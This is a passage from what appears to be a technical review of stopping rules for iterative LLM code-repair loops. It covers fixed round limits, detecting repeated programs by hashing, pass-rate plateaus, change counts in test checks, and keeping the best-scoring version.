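The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, and three to five is a reasonable default for ordinary models on short tasks. In the Terraform study, the average pass rate barely rose after the third round. In Adnan and Kuhn's review of earlier systems, the last 15 of LDB's 20 attempts added only 2.4%. A fixed limit stops too early for models that keep improving, such as the reasoning models in Zhang and Kothari's experiments. It also treats a program that has just started passing 20 more tests the same as one that has not changed since the first round.

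A loop can also stop when it produces a program it has seen before. To detect repeats, it stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for every version and compares each new hash with the earlier ones. Stopping loses nothing if the loop is deterministic and the model sees no history, because the loop would only repeat itself. In other loops, restarting or raising the temperature is a better response to a repeat than stopping. The loop should also check whether the program is unchanged only because an edit failed to apply, in which case asking for the edit again may be enough. The rule never stops a loop in which the model keeps writing the same slow algorithm in different code.

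Checking for a plateau in the pass rate detects some of those loops. Agyekum and Santos suggest stopping when the pass rate rises by less than half a percentage point in two consecutive rounds, but they did not test the rule. For a single program with 30 checks, each check is worth 3.3 points, so the rule means stopping after two consecutive rounds without a net gain. The rule would have stopped the string-program loop in Jaiswal and colleagues' study just before the model found the fix.

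Agyekum and Santos also propose stopping or raising an alert when many checks change at once. Their measure counts checks that appear, disappear or change result between two versions. It is easy to calculate and was much higher in rounds with a strict regression. But it also rises when a round fixes many checks, or when the model adds resources that bring new checks with them, so stopping on a high count could end the loop just after its best repair. Counting only checks that went from pass to fail would avoid this, but a single such failure is still a poor reason to stop, since many of these checks later pass again.

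Whichever rule ends the loop, the last version may not be the best one. A loop that stores every version with its test results can return the one that passes the most required checks, even if the final round made the code worse.
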